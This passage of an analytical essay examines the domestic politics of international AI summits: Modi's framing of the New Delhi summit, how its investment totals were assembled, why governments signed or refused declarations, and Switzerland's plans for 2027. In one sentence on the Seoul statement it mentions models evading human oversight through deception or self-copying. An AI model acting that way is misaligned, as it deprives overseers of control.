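Two days after the protest, Modi spoke about the summit at a rally in Meerut, Uttar Pradesh, where he was opening a metro line and a fast rail service. He repeatedly asked the crowd whether the conference had made them proud, according to the transcript on PMIndia. He compared it to a village wedding, where everyone helps make a good impression on the guests. He said Congress had turned a global event into an arena for its "dirty and shameless politics".

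Modi also told the crowd that the summit was not a BJP event and that no BJP leader had been there. The second claim was untrue, since Modi had opened the summit himself and Vaishnaw, another BJP politician, had announced its results. But the argument was clever. Unlike Mayhew's politicians, Modi credited the nation instead of himself, so any attack on the summit seemed like an attack on India, and he still won praise for hosting it.

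Congress responded by calling the speech a diversion from jobs, inflation and farmers' incomes (Deccan Chronicle, *Congress Slams Narendra Modi Speech in Meerut*). Gandhi defended the protesters and resumed his attacks on the trade deal (The Wire, 2026).

Several commentators thought the protest had helped the government. ThePrint's *Youth Congress, your foolish protest helped the Modi govt* (2026) said it got the government out of "the AI summit hole", because people forgot the summit's failures and talked about the disruption. The Tribune's *Congress scores another own goal* made the same judgement. They are probably right about the news coverage, since within two days the argument had moved from the government's competence to the opposition's behaviour.

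Modi evidently found the protest useful and raised it again on 27 February, according to PTI's *Congress not just removed clothes at AI Summit* (2026). He returned to it at a later rally in Rajasthan, where he compared Congress to the Muslim League, which had campaigned for the creation of Pakistan. Deccan Chronicle's *INC Has Become Muslim League-Maoist Cong, Tries to Defame Country* put the protest at the centre of that attack. By then Modi was using the summit as a test of patriotism, and its decisions about AI hardly featured.

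West Bengal, Tamil Nadu, Kerala, Assam and the territory of Puducherry were due to vote that spring. At Meerut, in Uttar Pradesh, which would not elect a state government until early 2027, Modi said opposition parties other than Congress were not to blame for the protest. He named the ruling parties of West Bengal and Tamil Nadu, which the BJP was about to fight at the polls, and thanked Congress's allies for condemning the protest. He gave up a line of attack in two large states to separate Congress from its partners, so he seems to have valued the summit more for national politics than for those campaigns.

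Indians' views of AI may have made it a safer subject for Modi than it had been for Sunak. In a survey by Ipsos (2026), 71 per cent of Indians thought AI's potential benefits to society far outweighed its environmental costs, compared with 33 per cent in both Britain and France. The question was about AI in general, not the summit, and online surveys in India tend to reach people who are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Many of the students who queued for the exhibition were probably also more urban and better educated than most Indians.

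## The $250 billion announced in New Delhi

On 20 February 2026, as the New Delhi summit was ending, the information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that companies had pledged more than $250 billion for AI infrastructure in India. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, had promised about $20 billion more. "I think the number is growing each day," he said, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Summit has attracted $250 bn investment for infrastructure* (2026). The government published a lower figure ten days later.

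### Three totals in two weeks

The first total was a forecast. On 17 February the government's Press Information Bureau reported Vaishnaw's "strong optimism" that more than $200 billion was likely to flow into Indian AI over the next two years. In a text under his own name, *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology*, he called this an "investment opportunity". Roy (2026) found in *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* that the total included money American companies had promised before the summit: $15 billion from Google in October 2025, $17.5 billion from Microsoft in December 2025, and $35 billion from Amazon. These pledges make up about a third of the $200 billion.

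By 20 February Vaishnaw was talking about pledges instead of hopes. The pledges covered data centres, computing, digital connectivity and power systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *$250 Billion Infra Commitments Secured at AI Summit* (2026). Power systems are a broad category, which gave officials considerable freedom over what to count. The venture capital figure had also risen from the about $17 billion Vaishnaw gave earlier that week in Entrepreneur India's *India to See Over $200 Billion in AI Investments*.

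Not all journalists adopted the new total. Reuters' *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India* gave both the minister's $250 billion and its own "more than $200 billion", and Nolan still used $200 billion in her headline on 23 February.

On 2 March the government put the total at $240 billion. Rediff's *AI Summit* (2026) lists the pledges in the official statement, and the five with a stated value add up to that amount.

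| Investor | Country | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries | India | $110 billion | Seven years |
| Adani | India | $100 billion | By 2035 |
| Google | United States | $15 billion | Five years, announced in October 2025 |
| Lightspeed Venture Partners | United States | $10 billion | None given |
| General Catalyst, a venture capital firm | United States | $5 billion | Five years |

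The last two entries are venture capital, which Vaishnaw had counted separately. Without them, the infrastructure pledges come to $225 billion, $25 billion less than he announced. He may have included Microsoft's $17.5 billion and some smaller projects that officials later left out.

Another $250 billion figure in the news that week came from Adani, which expected its $100 billion to trigger $150 billion of spending by other companies and so create a "$250 billion AI infrastructure ecosystem". The match with the minister's total seems to be a coincidence, but it made Adani's projection easy to mistake for money that investors had promised.

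### Reliance and Adani

Two Indian companies, Reliance and Adani, account for about 84 per cent of the $250 billion, so most of the money is domestic. Reliance's businesses include oil refining, shops and India's largest mobile network, while Adani runs ports and power stations. Some of the money will leave the country, because Reliance is filling its data centres with chips from the American company Nvidia.

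Both pledges are also spread over many years. The list of summit deals that Mandayam compiled for Reuters gives Reliance's pledge as $109.8 billion over seven years, or nearly $16 billion a year. Adani's comes to about $10 billion a year if it spends evenly until 2035. The heading in Mandayam's list has 2030, which would double the yearly amount, but the text below it and the government's statement both have 2035. Together the two companies would spend roughly $26 billion a year, or a little over $50 billion in the two years in which Vaishnaw expected $200 billion.

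It is still a large sum for India, though small compared with American spending. NBC News reported that the big American technology companies expected to spend more than $630 billion in 2026 alone.

Reliance's pledge looks very ambitious compared with what the company already invests. It promised 10 trillion rupees over seven years, or about 1.43 trillion a year. The entire group invested 1.44 trillion rupees in the year to March 2026, according to Reliance Industries' *Webcast & Transcript* (2026). To keep the promise, Reliance would have to roughly double its investment, stop investing in almost everything else, or count projects it was planning anyway.

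There are signs of the last of these. Business Today's *Vibrant Gujarat* (2026) reported that on 11 January, less than six weeks before the summit, Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, promised to invest 7 trillion rupees in Gujarat over five years. That is also about as much per year as the whole group now invests. The two promises overlap, because the January one included an AI data centre at Jamnagar, according to Outlook Business' *Vibrant Gujarat* (2026), and the same site was central to his summit pledge. Ambani had first announced gigawatt-scale data centres there in 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Reliance Industries to build GW-scale AI data center in Gujurat, India*.

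Modi opened the January event, as PMINDIA's *PM inaugurates Vibrant Gujarat Regional Conference for Kutch and Saurashtra Region* (2026) records. He had started the Vibrant Gujarat investment meetings in 2003 as the state's chief minister, so he had more than two decades' experience of events where business leaders announce large sums in front of a politician.

### The smaller deals

Several agreements between companies were more definite than the giant pledges from Reliance and Adani. *Business-to-Business Deals at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (India's World, 2026) contrasts those two companies' plans for their own spending with contracts that name a partner, a type of equipment and an amount of power.

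The most important deal was between OpenAI and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an IT company in the Tata Group. OpenAI became the first customer of TCS's new data-centre business, starting with 100 megawatts. The companies said this could grow to up to 1 gigawatt, ten times the initial amount. TCS also agreed to work with the chipmaker AMD on a design for a data centre of up to 200 megawatts.

Larsen & Toubro, an engineering company, proposed a venture with Nvidia that it described as India's largest gigawatt-scale "AI factory". The sites it named, in Chennai and Mumbai, totalled 70 megawatts. Yotta, an Indian data-centre company, promised a computing hub costing more than $2 billion. The American investment firm Blackstone led a $600 million funding round for Neysa, an Indian AI cloud start-up. G42, an Emirati AI company, planned to build a supercomputer in India with the American chipmaker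 Cerebras and an Indian state research centre.

Anthropic's main deal was for Infosys, another large Indian IT company, to use Claude models to build AI agents for banks, telecoms companies and manufacturers. The deal did not involve a data centre. Infosys already had customers in these industries, while Anthropic was just opening its Bengaluru office.

The venture capital is the hardest part of the total to find. Anirudh Suri, an Indian investor quoted by Tech Wire Asia (2026), said he had not seen as much of this money going to Indian AI entrepreneurs. Entrepreneur India reported that firms including Peak XV backed five companies with 1.6 billion rupees, or about $18 million, at a start-up competition during the summit. That is around a thousandth of the $17 billion Vaishnaw was then citing. Funds invest over several years, so the rest may come, but few people will notice if it doesn't.

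### What companies gain from a host's stage

Companies can announce data centres at any time, and many do so outside summits. A company gains most from announcing one at a summit if it wants something from the host government or the host's market.

India offers foreign AI companies a very large market, and they often need a local partner to reach it. OpenAI's deal with TCS lets it run its models inside India, which helps it meet the country's rules on where companies keep data. Google gives its paid AI service free to Reliance's hundreds of millions of mobile customers. The government had also just announced a long tax holiday for data centres, so investors had reason to stay on good terms with it.

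The government's goodwill matters even more to Reliance, because it affects so many of the company's businesses. At Reliance's results presentation in October 2026, executives complained of a tax that had reduced their margins on fuel and described an order that had made them divert raw materials to cooking gas. They also said they hoped the government would give gas producers more freedom over prices. At the company's annual meeting in June, Ambani opened by congratulating "our beloved Prime Minister" on his record time in office.

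None of this proves Ambani made the AI pledge to please Modi. In his summit speech, published as *Mukesh Ambani, Chairman and Managing Director, Reliance Industries Limited*, he called the money "patient, disciplined, nation-building capital" and said it was not "for chasing valuation". Four months later Reliance's telecoms arm, Jio, applied to sell shares to the public. Investors valued Jio at nearly $137 billion on its first day of trading, in October. The plan to bring AI to every Indian may have helped the sale, even if that wasn't its original purpose.

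Appearing beside the prime minister is useful to a company but not essential. Larsen & Toubro announced its venture with Nvidia even though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had cancelled his visit at the last minute. Appearing with Modi also doesn't guarantee lasting goodwill. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had joined him on stage, but by June Amodei's criticism of the summit had caused a political storm, according to Outlook India's *Can India Win the AI Race?* (2026).

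A government hoping for a company's data centre may also be reluctant to press the company in public about dangerous models, particularly when both want good publicity from the summit. Investment announcements could plausibly weaken a summit on safety in this way. The New Delhi commitments included nothing on severe risks, which is consistent with this explanation, but the American government's opposition to global rules could explain the omission equally well.

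### Jamnagar and other projects by late 2026

Reliance has fallen behind its first deadline. At the summit, Ambani said that construction had begun at Jamnagar and that more than 120 megawatts would come online in the second half of 2026, according to DeshGujarat's *First 120 MW phase of Jamnagar AI data centre to go live* (2026). He repeated the promise to shareholders in June.

On 30 October an analyst asked Reliance where it would invest over the next year. V. Srikanth, its chief financial officer, replied that 44 megawatts would be ready in four to six months and that another 120 megawatts "will take some time". The first part should therefore open between late February and the end of April 2027, at just over a third of the promised size.

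A delay of a few months is ordinary in construction, so spending is a better sign of progress. Ambani had said the seven years would start in 2026, but Srikanth told the analysts that the group's capital spending was almost flat. In the same presentation, a Jio executive said the company had completed its capital spending, though he seems to have meant mainly its 5G network. Data centre builders often buy the expensive chips late, so spending could still rise sharply.

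Doan and colleagues put the price in France at $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 164 megawatts Srikanth described would cost about $7 billion to $8 billion, or about 7 per cent of the pledge.

In June, Meta agreed to lease space in a separate 168-megawatt data centre that Reliance will build in Jamnagar within two years, according to Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026). The site will serve Meta's operations worldwide. Ambani had said at the summit that India "cannot afford to rent intelligence", but much of his first large AI site will now be rented to an American company. Srikanth said that in such projects the customer pays for the chips, while Reliance supplies the building, electricity and telecoms.

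The summit probably did little to bring Jamnagar about, since the plan was already 18 months old and builders were at work.

The American cloud companies likewise made their largest promises to India at other times. Google and Microsoft announced theirs in late 2025, and Amazon added $13 billion in July 2026, raising its pledge to $48 billion by 2030. Prokerala's *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026) described the three companies' combined pledges as money for AI and cloud computing, but it put the AI and cloud part of Amazon's plans at just over $21 billion. Counting only that part of Amazon's pledge, the three companies' total is about $54 billion.

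A defender of the summit could argue that these companies already knew in late 2025 that India would host next, and may have wanted to please it early. That is possible, but Amazon's extra $13 billion came well after the summit ended.

Public computing is easier to track because the government publishes figures on its use. By August it had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million hours on its subsidised chips, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The 38,000 chips it had before the summit could supply that much in about ten days. The scheme has so far approved far less computing than its chip count suggests, unless the developers of large Indian models receive their time under a separate allocation.

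### New Delhi and Paris compared

The French and Indian totals look alike in a headline, but officials built them from different kinds of money.

| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Official total | €109 billion | Over $250 billion for infrastructure, then $240 billion including venture capital |
| Foreign share | At least 85 per cent, with the Emirati pledge at its ceiling | 12.5 per cent of the $240 billion |
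| Time span | "The coming years", with no common end date | Mostly five to ten years |
| Announced earlier | Amazon's pledge of May 2024, if officials counted it | Google's $15 billion, and the Jamnagar part of Reliance's pledge |

Macron could more credibly claim to have attracted foreign investors, which he said was his aim. Modi could say that Indian companies were building India's AI, which suited his theme of self-reliance and spared him the accusation Macron faced of begging from foreigners.

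Fluidstack could leave France when it found bigger contracts in America, but Reliance and Adani are very unlikely to leave India. The greater risk there is that they will build late or relabel investments they would have made anyway.

The slower timetable at Jamnagar became public because Reliance is a listed company whose executives have to answer analysts' questions every quarter. Voters will have to wait longer to judge the pledges as a whole. India's next general election is due in 2029, three years before Reliance's seven years are up, and Adani's deadline falls after even the following election, due in 2034.

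## Signing and refusing to sign: the United States, Britain and China

Governments that only attend an AI summit can also use it to impress people at home. They decide whom to send, what to announce that week and whether to endorse the declaration, though they don't choose the theme or the venue. The United States and Britain have each refused to endorse a declaration once. China has endorsed the main declaration at three of the four summits.

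| Text | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed, as host | Endorsed |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | Endorsed | Endorsed, as co-host | Not invited to the leaders' session |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Attended the meeting but did not endorse |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Refused | Endorsed |
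| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

### Kamala Harris in London

President Joe Biden sent his vice president, Kamala Harris, to the Bletchley Park summit. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies working on advanced models to notify the government and report on their safety tests, which many had already agreed to do voluntarily (GZERO Media, 2023). On the summit's first day, Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London, 50 miles from Bletchley Park. She announced an American AI safety institute, six days after Sunak had promised the world's first, and said 30 countries had joined an American declaration on military AI.

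American officials were open about wanting to lead. In *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen*, Allen (2023) had presented the trip as a way to advance the administration's global leadership on AI. A White House official said the speech was meant to "re-assert US global leadership on AI" (Stickings, 2023, *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*). Harris's aides were blunter, telling Politico that she wanted to tell every country, including Britain, that the American approach should be its blueprint (reprinted in Tech Oversight Project, 2024, *FLASHBACK*).

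Harris also disagreed with Sunak about what the summit should cover. She asked governments to deal with the "full spectrum" of AI risks. Her examples included a faulty algorithm that denies an elderly person health care and an abusive partner who threatens a woman with explicit fake photographs. Voters could picture these harms more easily than a loss of control over future models.

MacAskill and Coulter (2023) reported in *US Vice President Harris calls for action* that some British executives and politicians thought Washington was trying to overshadow Sunak. Harris had invited research groups to a private event at the embassy that afternoon, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley Park early. An official in Britain's technology department said it was "not necessarily a bad thing" that the Americans had timed a "policy blitz" for the summit, but that the British would prefer their guests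 to stay. The Politico report began with the claim that Harris had shown Sunak who was boss.

Sunak told Politico he thought "the opposite" and was pleased the Americans had chosen that moment for the speech and the order. It would have been awkward for him to say anything else, but he had a point. A summit on advanced AI would have meant little without the country where most of the leading companies are based, and Harris's announcements made the occasion look more important. Matt Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had given British leadership a "full-throated endorsement" on stage at Bletchley Park.

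The executive order probably did Sunak more harm in Parliament the following week. At the committee's hearing, its Conservative chair, Greg Clark, judged his own government against the American measures. A draft White House memorandum would give every federal agency 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer. British public bodies had published only six reports in over a year under a voluntary standard for disclosing their use of algorithms. When Clark said Britain was "already behind", Emran Mian replied that it was moving very quickly on safety.

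Harris's search for credit also seems to have sped up the administration's executive order on AI. According to Politico, she "doesn't like to come empty handed" on foreign trips and had been pressing White House staff for a timetable since June so that she could bring a finished order to London. The administration had already decided to issue one, so the summit could have affected only its timing. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

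The speech was useful to Harris at home. Her office circulated selected press coverage in the White House's *ICYMI* ("in case you missed it"), which also mentioned that the trip was her fourteenth abroad as vice president. In July 2024, the day after Biden left the presidential race, the Tech Oversight Project, an American campaign group, reissued the Politico article to promote her record on AI.

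### Vance's speech and the American refusal in Paris

JD Vance, Trump's vice president, spoke at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, during his first foreign trip in office. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and added, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists four priorities from Vance's speech. He wanted American AI to be the world's standard, governments to avoid excessive regulation, developers to keep ideological bias out of their systems, and AI to benefit workers. The last two had little to do with foreign leaders and were aimed at Trump's supporters. The Associated Press's *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025) presents the speech as applying Trump's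 slogan to technology.

American conservatives liked Vance's speech. In *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Hodges (2025) wrote that Vance had put the European Union, the big technology companies and the Chinese Communist Party on notice. All three are popular targets on the American right. Hodges also quoted Vance's assurance, which got less attention, that not all concerns about safety would "go out the window".

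The American government did not explain why it would not sign the Paris statement, according to the Law Gazette. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentioned reports that American officials had objected to the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". These reports are plausible, since a year later the head of the American delegation in New Delhi complained of "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity".

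Putnam noted that leaders sometimes gain by loudly rejecting a deal, and Vance had little to lose by rejecting this one. Signing would have brought the United States no money, market access or protection. It would also have undercut Vance's message, because he would have been endorsing a text on sustainability and inclusion on the day he told Europeans to worry less about risk. DW reported that he left after his speech and so was not there when Macron defended regulation in the closing address.

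### An endorsement in New Delhi alongside a rejection of global governance

The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later without softening its position on global rules. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the delegation. On 20 February 2026, the day before India released the declaration, he told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) does not mention the declaration his government was about to endorse. In the same speech, he said that governments did not help their people by joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

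Kratsios welcomed the change in the summits' names from safety to action to impact, but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic. He thought too many international forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, still had "a general atmosphere of fear". He objected to rules made above the national level, but accepted that regulation could help earn the public's trust. In the United States, he wanted it to protect children, workers and intellectual property, and to prevent censorship.

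Most of the speech was a sales pitch for American AI. Kratsios argued that a country gains "real AI sovereignty" by buying the best available chips, data centres and models and running them under its own control, while its own companies catch up. He announced several measures to encourage this:

- Under a National Champions Initiative, the US government would help to integrate foreign AI companies' products with American technology.
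- American development and export-credit agencies, along with a new World Bank fund, would help poorer countries finance their purchases.
- A Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, would send American volunteers to help foreign public services use AI.
- An AI Agent Standards Initiative would promote standards led by industry.

The delegation also included the under secretary of commerce, William Kimmitt, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* observed that Kratsios had taken account of how many countries wanted their own AI. This was clever, since Macron had used sovereignty to argue for depending less on the United States. "They build it; it's yours," Kratsios said of American companies and their data centres. Four months later his government stopped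 foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, which must have made that promise harder to believe.

The American endorsement is more consistent with Kratsios's speech than it seems, because the declaration mostly asked governments to "take note" of voluntary projects and created nothing he would have called governance. Endorsing it pleased India, which joined the American-led Pax Silica group on the day he spoke. He could still report to Washington that he had rejected global governance in front of the world's leaders, and few American voters were likely to check whether the United States was among the 92 endorsers.

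### Britain's reasons for not signing in Paris

Britain's refusal in Paris was more surprising, because Britain had started the summits. Keir Starmer's government said it agreed with much of the statement, but its spokesman told the BBC that the text was too unclear about how global governance would work in practice and did not deal properly with the harder questions about national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

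On its face, this is a serious objection. The Paris statement did not mention the most capable models or the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had promised at the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted. A government that cared about those subjects could reasonably decline to endorse a text that dropped them.

Starmer's office also gave a slightly different reason. In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, a spokesman said the statement did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security". Vance had used the word "opportunity" too, but the Paris organisers had also emphasised it, in a week of investment announcements. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with.

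Many people therefore suspected that Britain was following the United States. Starmer's spokesman denied it, saying, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest." But Trump had just decided to put tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, including Britain's, and the BBC understood that Britain would not retaliate immediately, to stay on good terms with him. Refusing to sign an AI statement was an easy way to avoid another disagreement. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* said the refusals widened the gap between the American and European approaches to the economy.

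British officials never gave much more detail. In July 2025, after a question in the House of Lords, Twycross (2025), a minister in the culture department, wrote to a peer, repeating the February statement almost word for word. She did not identify any passage Britain had objected to or any wording it had proposed. But she pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it had not rejected the summit as a whole.

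The best test of Britain's official reason for not signing in Paris came a year later in New Delhi. The declaration there contained even less about national security than the Paris one and no mention of risk, yet Britain endorsed it. If a lack of substance on security was enough to stop Britain from signing in 2025, it should have done so again in 2026. The more obvious difference is that the United States had also endorsed the New Delhi text. Starmer's government may also have decided that a second refusal would look like abandoning the summits, and the New Delhi text required so little that it was easy to accept. The evidence is circumstantial, but it favours the view that Washington's position influenced Britain's decision in Paris.

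At home, the refusal pleased some businesses and disappointed campaigners. Tim Flagg, the head of the AI trade body UKAI, "cautiously" welcomed it. He was concerned about balancing environmental responsibility with the industry's need for energy and wanted to keep working closely with American partners. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact said the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe and ethical AI.

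Dudfield's criticism was about Britain's credibility on AI safety, which it could not easily replace. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) wrote in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain had become a leader in coordinating work on AI safety but had limited leverage. Britain lacked America's direct influence over the companies, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. It depended on other governments believing that it took safety seriously and could bring rivals together.

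Britain might even have strengthened that reputation by saying bluntly that the Paris text was too weak on dangerous models. Instead it gave a brief and rather vague explanation and joined Vance, who had come to argue for less talk of safety, in refusing to sign. The Law Gazette noticed that the two governments had apparently refused for opposite reasons, but most headlines grouped them together. Three days later Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute, which made the refusal look even more like a move towards the American position.

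### China as a responsible power

The Chinese government presented its attendance at Bletchley Park as a contribution to world order. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, led the delegation. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* reported his offer to "contribute China's wisdom" to an international framework, and its headline listed China first and Britain, the host, last. The state broadcaster CGTN (2023) described China as a developing country that wanted to pool ideas with everyone else. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the delegation also called for developing countries to have more say.

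Wu used the summit to promote a Chinese alternative. Two weeks earlier, President Xi Jinping had proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road investment programme. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025) lists the initiative's principles as a people-centred approach, AI for the good of humanity, fairness and inclusiveness, and joint governance. The ministry says Xi charted the course for global AI governance. Chinese officials could therefore endorse the British declaration and still tell people at home and in the developing world that the leading ideas were Xi's.

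Recognition as a responsible power was useful to China. The United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips, partly because it treated China as a security threat, and Western governments were deciding among themselves how to test powerful models. Attending the summit let China argue that nobody could govern AI without it. A Chinese minister signing beside an American one also made China look like one of the two countries that mattered in AI.

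Like Sunak, Chinese leaders wanted credit for acting responsibly but also worried about the technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, found that concern about catastrophic risks had grown inside China's AI community since the Bletchley Park summit and that Chinese leaders had repeatedly praised the event. Premier Li Qiang and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called for measures to keep AI under human control.

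Signing also required little change from China. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Chinese rules on AI were already "much more stringent than anything we have in the west", partly because a government that doesn't allow free speech has to control what models can say. China therefore had its own reasons to supervise developers, and a general promise of safe AI suited it.

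China was more selective in Seoul, where it attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign the resulting statement. The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT* lists China among the countries at the meeting. The official text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), names 27 countries and the EU but not China, so the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada was wrong to write that Chinese representatives signed it. As CSIS noted, the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so its absence from the leaders' declaration was not a refusal.

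The ministers' statement was much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped people to make chemical or biological weapons, or evaded human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. They also promised to promote credible outside testing of advanced models. China gave no clear public reason for staying out. It may have objected to the testing, or to joining a process led by American allies after being kept out of the leaders' session the day before. Six weeks later it issued its own text, the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), which also called for safe and controllable AI.

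China behaved similarly at a separate series of summits on military AI. In 2023 it endorsed a modest "call to action" in The Hague, but the next year it declined to join a more concrete "blueprint" in Seoul, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* cited observers who suspected that China wanted to remain free to compete with the American armed forces. The analysis also suggested that China may feel it already has enough influence over AI rules without such texts.

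Paris was an unusually good opportunity for China, which looked more cooperative than the United States without having to give anything up. The summit's statement favoured open models, which Chinese companies were releasing and Chinese representatives were keen to defend. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said in Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* that openness helped people find safety flaws and that the secrecy of some large companies' models was more worrying. Vance warned governments against depending on cheap technology from authoritarian states, but the United States then refused to sign the statement and China signed it.

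China's endorsement in New Delhi took even less effort. One participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation there "almost nonexistent".

### What a signature costs

The declarations create no legal duty, so the only risks of signing one are political. A signatory might have to explain itself if it later did the opposite, or it might annoy an ally or voters who disliked the text. For most governments these risks are tiny, because few people at home will read the declaration.

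Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an earlier hope that international bodies would let governments "signal sincere commitment" to AI that benefits everyone. A signature can signal sincerity only if signing is burdensome enough to deter insincere governments. When signing requires almost nothing, a government that intends to test dangerous models and one that only wants the publicity will both sign.

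Natorski also shows why rivals can accept the same text. International documents on AI, including the Bletchley Declaration, typically balance great opportunities against serious risks. A minister can therefore emphasize whichever message is more popular at home.

Refusing to sign can be more informative than signing because it is rarer and attracts attention. Vance's refusal accurately signaled to Americans that their new government would not accept international pressure to regulate AI. Britain's refusal was harder to interpret because its officials said they agreed with most of the statement.

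Hosts have evidently weakened some wording to win signatures. Clifford said the British team "had to keep the declaration relatively high-level" because of differences between China and the West. He said disagreement remained over whether companies should publish powerful models openly, how broadly to define safety, and what to do about the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention open models or market concentration. Still, Clifford thought the negotiators had achieved something by agreeing on what frontier AI was, which had been contentious before they began.

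In Seoul, the hosts settled for a more specific ministers' statement without China's signature. France kept the words "inclusive and sustainable" in the title of its declaration despite the reported American objection, and lost the American signature. Macron could accept that because he had the €109 billion to announce and a home audience that would not blame him for a disagreement with Trump.

India wanted a long list of endorsers that included both the United States and China, and its declaration was the easiest of the summit declarations to endorse. Its milder wording on safety seems meant to accommodate the Americans, although the Indian government had its own reasons to talk more about opportunity than danger.

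## Switzerland, the UAE and Britain: the contest to host from 2027

Switzerland published its reasons for hosting two years before its summit, which makes them easier to check than those of earlier hosts. On 25 June 2025 the Federal Council, the seven ministers who jointly govern the country, announced that it wanted to hold an AI summit in Geneva in 2027. The Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) gives its motives as helping to shape the international debate, reinforcing the country's position as a research and innovation hub, and highlighting international law and fundamental rights. Governments rarely include embarrassing motives in a press release, but the Council issued this one before it could have a disappointing result to explain away.

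The economic motive has lasted better than the legal one. In August 2026 the Swiss Federal Council chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Its announcement, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), does not mention international law or fundamental rights, though both could return in the detailed programme. The Swiss have brought back the word "safe" after India left "safety" out of the New Delhi Declaration, but they apply it to how people use AI and do not mention the most capable models.

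### Geneva's organisers and sponsors

Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, attended the Bletchley Park and Paris summits and said in Paris that Switzerland would like to host one. In January 2026 the government announced that it had secured the funding but left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president that year, confirmed there on 19 February that Switzerland was ready to host. He called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

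The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, a conference centre. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the federal communications office (BAKOM), also describes "Road to Geneva", a series of preparatory events for governments, businesses, researchers and campaign groups.

If the summit succeeds, it is unclear which Swiss politician would get the credit. Parmelin's year as president ends six months before the summit opens. Rösti's department leads the preparations, but the overall coordinator is Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Federal elections are due in October 2027, but voters choose only the parliament, which then elects the ministers. Credit in Mayhew's sense depends on an audience believing that one person is responsible, which the Swiss system makes unusually difficult.

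Parmelin did get a little credit for his trip to New Delhi. The government's headline describes him meeting Modi and "securing" Geneva as the venue. On the sidelines of the summit, he also held talks with the leaders of Estonia and Finland, Britain's deputy prime minister and the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, according to BAKOM. Much of what Switzerland has gained so far is this sort of access, which is useful to a small country outside the EU, the G7 and the G20.

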